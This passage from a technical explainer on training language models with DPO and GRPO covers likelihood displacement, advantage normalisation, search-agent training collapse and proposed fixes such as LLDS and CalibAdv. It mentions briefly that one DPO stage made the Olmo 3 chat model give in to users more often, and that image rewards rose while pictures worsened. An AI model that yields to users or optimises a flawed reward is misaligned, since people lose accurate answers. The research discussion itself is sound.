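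A preferred response that appears in only one pair has won every comparison, and its implied chance of winning is always below 100%, so the rule predicts that its probability will always rise. It did rise when Kim and colleagues trained on one pair, but when they trained on many pairs at once, many preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to interference between similar responses. The rule doesn't account for this interference or for the requirement that probabilities add up to one.

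The rule also compares a response only with its opponents in the dataset. In the example at the start, the 8-point answer always beats the 6-point one, so DPO raises its probability even though the model can write 9-point answers. If the model's own 9-point answers were added to the comparisons and made up three quarters of its opponents, the 8-point answer would win only 25% of the time, and DPO would lower its probability from the first step.

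A fall in the preferred response's probability is the right outcome if the lost probability goes to better answers, and a failure if it goes to worse ones, as in catastrophic displacement. Loss functions that always protect the preferred response prevent both outcomes. The probabilities of the labelled responses can't show which outcome occurred. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that these probabilities followed very similar paths on CLAIR pairs and on pairs with newly written GPT-4 Turbo answers, although only the CLAIR pairs improved the model.

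Engineers can tell them apart by sampling. Before training, they can check how often the preferred responses beat the model's own answers to the same prompts. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest a similar check for choosing between APO-zero and APO-down, in which a reward model scores each pair. After training, engineers can have the old and new models answer held-out prompts, and compare those answers with each other and with the preferred responses.

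These comparisons need to cover more than general quality. The Olmo 3 chat model's score on MATH rose from 65.1% to 79.6% during the same DPO stage that made it give in to users more often.

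## Search agents trained with group-relative rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also learns from comparisons, but it compares answers the model has just written instead of a fixed set of pairs. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, typically 4 to 16, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. GRPO uses fewer computing resources than proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward.

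### Advantages without an absolute level

The size and direction of each push depend on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the example of four attempts at a maths problem with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

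| Rewards in the group | Advantage of the last answer | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.800, 0.800, 0.800, 0.801 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO reinforces the best answer in a poor group as strongly as the best answer in a good group. It subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any constant added to all the rewards, just as such a constant cancels in a reward model's loss. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which also cancels the scale of the rewards.

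When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a study of models that operate phone apps, found that such groups became dominant as training went on, mostly because every attempt succeeded. This does little harm when the attempts all succeed, but the model also learns nothing when they all fail, and those are the problems it most needs to learn.

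*EFRame* (2025) points out that when the reward has several parts, a minor part can dominate the advantages in these groups. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer plus a bonus of up to 0.01 for brevity. If all four answers in a group are wrong and only the shortest earns the bonus, its advantage is 1.73, about the same as if it were the only right answer.

### Tiny differences between images

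*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of amplification in image generators. Reward models often give almost identical scores to similar pictures, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these small differences into large advantages. In the experiments, rewards kept rising while the pictures got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark images. Wang and colleagues call the cause "illusory advantage".

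In their remedy, another model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's share of wins becomes its reward. They report a 5.84% improvement on their own benchmark. However, this reward is even more relative than the original. If the comparisons put four pictures in a consistent order, the win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however good or bad the pictures are.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the wider spread of the win rates, but GRPO removes that spread when it normalises the rewards. Scores of 0.703, 0.702, 0.701 and 0.700 give exactly the same advantages as those four win rates. The improvement more likely comes from the other cause they propose, that comparing similar pictures is more reliable than scoring each one separately. Changing the normalisation alone wouldn't be enough, because the original reward model gave dark pictures higher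 scores and a better optimiser would still produce them.

### A minimum for the baseline

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, keep one fixed point on the reward scale. They replace the group mean with

baseline = max(group mean, lowest reward that counts as correct).

If rewards of 0.5 or more count as correct, every answer in the group with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 falls below the baseline, so training makes all four less likely. In the group with rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the best answer still gets a positive advantage. A group of identical failures now provides a training signal too, but a group of identical successes still doesn't.

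In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to judge which of two solutions to a problem is correct. In one case, the model rated the wrong solution higher and received a reward of −1. Because this was above the group's mean of −1.125, the mistake had a positive advantage under GRPO. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of all answers were failures with positive advantages.

Compared with GRPO, the fixed threshold lowered accuracy on the type of problem used in training, but raised it or left it almost unchanged on the other type. After training on coding problems, the model scored 65.5% on coding and 61.7% on maths, compared with 67.1% and 60.2% for GRPO. After training on maths, it scored 61.5% on maths and 47.2% on coding, compared with 63.0% and 47.0% for GRPO.

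### Right answers that gain little probability

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a wrong answer can never beat the group's average. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, proved that GRPO then becomes a comparison between two groups, the right answers and the wrong ones. If a share p of the answers is right, the advantages are

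right: √((1 − p) / p), wrong: −√(p / (1 − p)).

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If six are right, the values are 0.58 and −1.73. In both cases, the eight advantages add up to zero.

To find out whether GRPO can make right answers less likely, as DPO can with preferred responses, the team ran a single-update test:

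1. Start from a fresh copy of the model for each question.
2. Sample eight answers, and drop the question if all of them are right or all are wrong.
3. Make one GRPO update.
4. Measure the average change in the log-probability of the right answers.

Since each copy trains on only one question, interference between questions can't affect the result. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the right answers became less likely on a significant share of the questions. With two small Qwen models, their likelihood rose very little on many questions. The team calls both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement.

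Repeating the update with all negative advantages set to zero made the right answers gain several times as much on many questions. On some, however, they gained less, so pushing wrong answers down can also help.

Dropping the negative updates from a full training run made the final model slightly worse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.14% on five maths benchmarks after ordinary GRPO and 39.84% after training with positive updates only. This is weak evidence, because one problem on a 30-question exam accounts for half of the difference.

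The right answers that gained least tended to be in groups with wrong answers that were almost correct. One question asked how many odd primes are below 30. A wrong answer listed all nine but missed 29 when counting them, and so gave eight. GRPO penalises the correct list as strongly as the miscount.

The team's remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on the parts of a wrong answer that most resemble the right answers. It uses the similarity of hidden states, which also predicted displacement in DPO, to estimate how much penalising each token would lower the probability of the right answers. In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens consistently helped the right answers, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

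In full training runs, NTHR beat GRPO by 0.8 to 2.4 points on average. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-3B, came almost entirely from five extra correct answers on a 40-question test. On two of the other four benchmarks, the model did slightly worse with NTHR than with GRPO.

### How search agents collapse

A search agent answers a question over several turns. It writes some reasoning and a query, reads the passages a search engine returns, and searches again or gives its answer. Search-R1, an open training recipe, rewards only the final answer. When engineers use it with GRPO, the reward often drops to zero partway through training and the model starts to write gibberish.

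Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, traced the collapse to lazy likelihood displacement. They followed the probability of correct responses during training and found three phases:

1. Until about step 60, it hardly changed, although the reward was rising.
2. From step 60 to step 120, it fell slowly. The reward kept rising and the gradients stayed stable.
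3. After about step 120, it fell sharply. The gradients grew rapidly until training collapsed.

The reward was therefore a late sign of the problem. When the single-update test was repeated on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the correct responses became less likely on more than half of the questions between steps 120 and 140.

Meanwhile, the share of wrong responses whose first query was correct rose from a low level to about 60% by step 140. The team counted a wrong response's first query as correct if it retrieved the same passages as a correct response. For example, two responses to a question about the 2015 final of Australia's rugby league sent equivalent queries and received the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and the other "North Queensland", which the checker marked as wrong.

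GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it penalises a good search query when the response is wrong. Suppose two of five responses are right, with advantages of 1.22, and three are wrong, with advantages of −0.82. If one right response and two wrong ones open with the same good query, the advantages on that query add up to about −0.4, and training makes it less likely. If all five responses open with it, the advantages add up to zero, so training doesn't reinforce the query.

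The decline then reinforces itself. Each update changes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so the effect is nine times as strong on a token with a probability of 0.1 as on one with a probability of 0.9. As responses become less likely, the penalties on wrong ones grow stronger and do more to lower the probability of similar right ones, which makes responses less likely still. Deng and colleagues call this a death spiral. Search results contribute to it because the model didn't write them, and it assigns lower probabilities to its own text after reading them. The probability of its responses fell with each additional round of searching.

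The reward is absolute. A correct answer gets the full reward however good the other responses are, and a model that writes gibberish gets nothing, so the collapsed model is not a degenerate optimum. The failure comes from the path training takes, as it did when the hardest negative examples pushed FaceNet towards a constant encoder, even though that encoder had a high loss. Engineers can therefore keep the reward and change only the updates.

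### A penalty for lost probability

The team's remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the GRPO loss when good responses lose probability. It covers every response with an advantage of zero or more:

penalty = average over tokens of max(0, old log-probability − new log-probability).

The tokens of a turn count only if the turn as a whole has become less likely. For example, if the log-probabilities of three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the turn has become less likely, and the two decreases add 0.4 to the sum before averaging. If the second token had gained 0.5 instead, the turn would have become more likely and would add nothing.

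Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four versions of Qwen2.5 tested, while training with the LLDS penalty stayed stable. The penalty has to be strong enough, however. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training collapsed at about step 200 without the penalty and at about step 220 with a weight of 0.01, but was still stable at step 500 with a weight of 0.2.

On seven question-answering benchmarks, LLDS raised the average share of exactly correct answers for the Qwen2.5-7B base model from 0.350 to 0.480, a relative gain of 37.1%. The baseline is the published Search-R1 result from the best point before collapse, so the comparison is with a model that still worked.

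Deng and colleagues report a relative gain of 45.2% for the 3B base model, but their scores for the same training data rise from 0.312 to 0.440, a gain of 41%. The 45.2% figure matches a baseline of 0.303 from a smaller training set. Much of the gain comes from a variant of LLDS that protects the final answer less than the reasoning and queries, which led the model to search more than twice per question instead of once. Plain LLDS reached only 0.360, a gain of 15.4%.

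Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested the method independently. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 58 of 205 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at step 40. The likelihood penalty prevented both collapses and raised Qwen's average score from 49.15 to 54.70 and Llama's from 44.75 to 49.52. But with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, training with the penalty never produced a usable model. Wu and colleagues think the penalty restricted exploration too much.

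### Other explanations for the collapse

Wu and colleagues blame an excess of negative advantages, which push the model away from well-formed text without enough positive ones to counteract them. They also found that for Qwen2.5-7B, about 44% of the search steps that GRPO penalised were probably correct, because all the passages they retrieved had also appeared in successful responses. In a sample of steps that met this test, human annotators judged 89% to be helpful.

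Their method, CalibAdv, reduces the penalties on such steps and balances the positive and negative advantages on the final answer. Every response, right or wrong, starts with the marker that opens the model's reasoning. CalibAdv also puts this marker in the prompt, so training no longer adjusts its probability. That change alone allowed the 7B model to finish training, although about 7% of its outputs were still close to nonsense. This supports the view that penalising text shared by right and wrong responses causes much of the damage.

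Another explanation is that engineers usually generate responses with one program and train the model with another, and small numerical differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the effect with a generator that matches the training program exactly. With this generator, Qwen3-1.7B's reward stayed at about 0.93 during GRPO training on maths problems. With vLLM, a standard generator, the reward in one set-up fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and was close to zero after step 1,665.

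Software mismatch can therefore ruin a training run even when the model uses no search results. It may have contributed to the search agents' collapse, because Deng and colleagues also used vLLM. But those agents collapsed much sooner, within 300 steps, and LLDS stabilised them without removing the mismatch.

Outdated weights in the generator can create a feedback loop in which a biased update moves the trained model further from the generator, making the next update more biased. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this lag from numerical error, which stays roughly constant. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on number puzzles. Accuracy reached 46.5% with an up-to-date generator. Without any correction, it was 26.4% with a low-precision generator and 0.2% with one that kept its initial weights.

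*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) attributes the collapse of search agents to drift between successive versions of the model. Its penalty on that drift improved on Search-R1 by 10.6 points. LLDS also limits how far the model moves in one update, so its success doesn't prove that displacement started the collapse. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) provides independent evidence of the decline itself, having found that valid responses became less likely during training in two smaller models, on household, shopping and search tasks.

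### Why PPO was steadier

Deng and colleagues object that the software explanation doesn't account for why PPO has been more stable than GRPO in comparable search-agent training. The software mismatch could still contribute if GRPO is more sensitive to it than PPO is.

PPO's critic may explain the difference, because it can update its prediction in the middle of a response. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.3 at the start and 0.6 after a good query, but the final answer is wrong and earns no reward. In the simplest version of the calculation, the query gets a credit of 0.3 and the answer gets a penalty of 0.6. GRPO compares the whole response with the group's average, so it penalises both. *SeeUPO* (2026) identifies this gap between the expected reward at the start and at a later turn as a source of bias in group-relative methods. It adds that a critic helps only if it is accurate, which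 is difficult over many turns.

*Turn-PPO* (2025) supports this explanation with tests on an online-shopping task and a box-pushing puzzle, where PPO prevented much of the collapse seen with GRPO. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a search agent trained with PPO didn't collapse, but it also received rewards for good intermediate queries, so PPO may not be the only reason.

PPO was more stable than GRPO in the published Search-R1 results, but it didn't always produce a better search agent. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, PPO scored 0.431, while GRPO's best result before collapse was 0.350. With the 3B base model, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO (0.312 versus 0.303).
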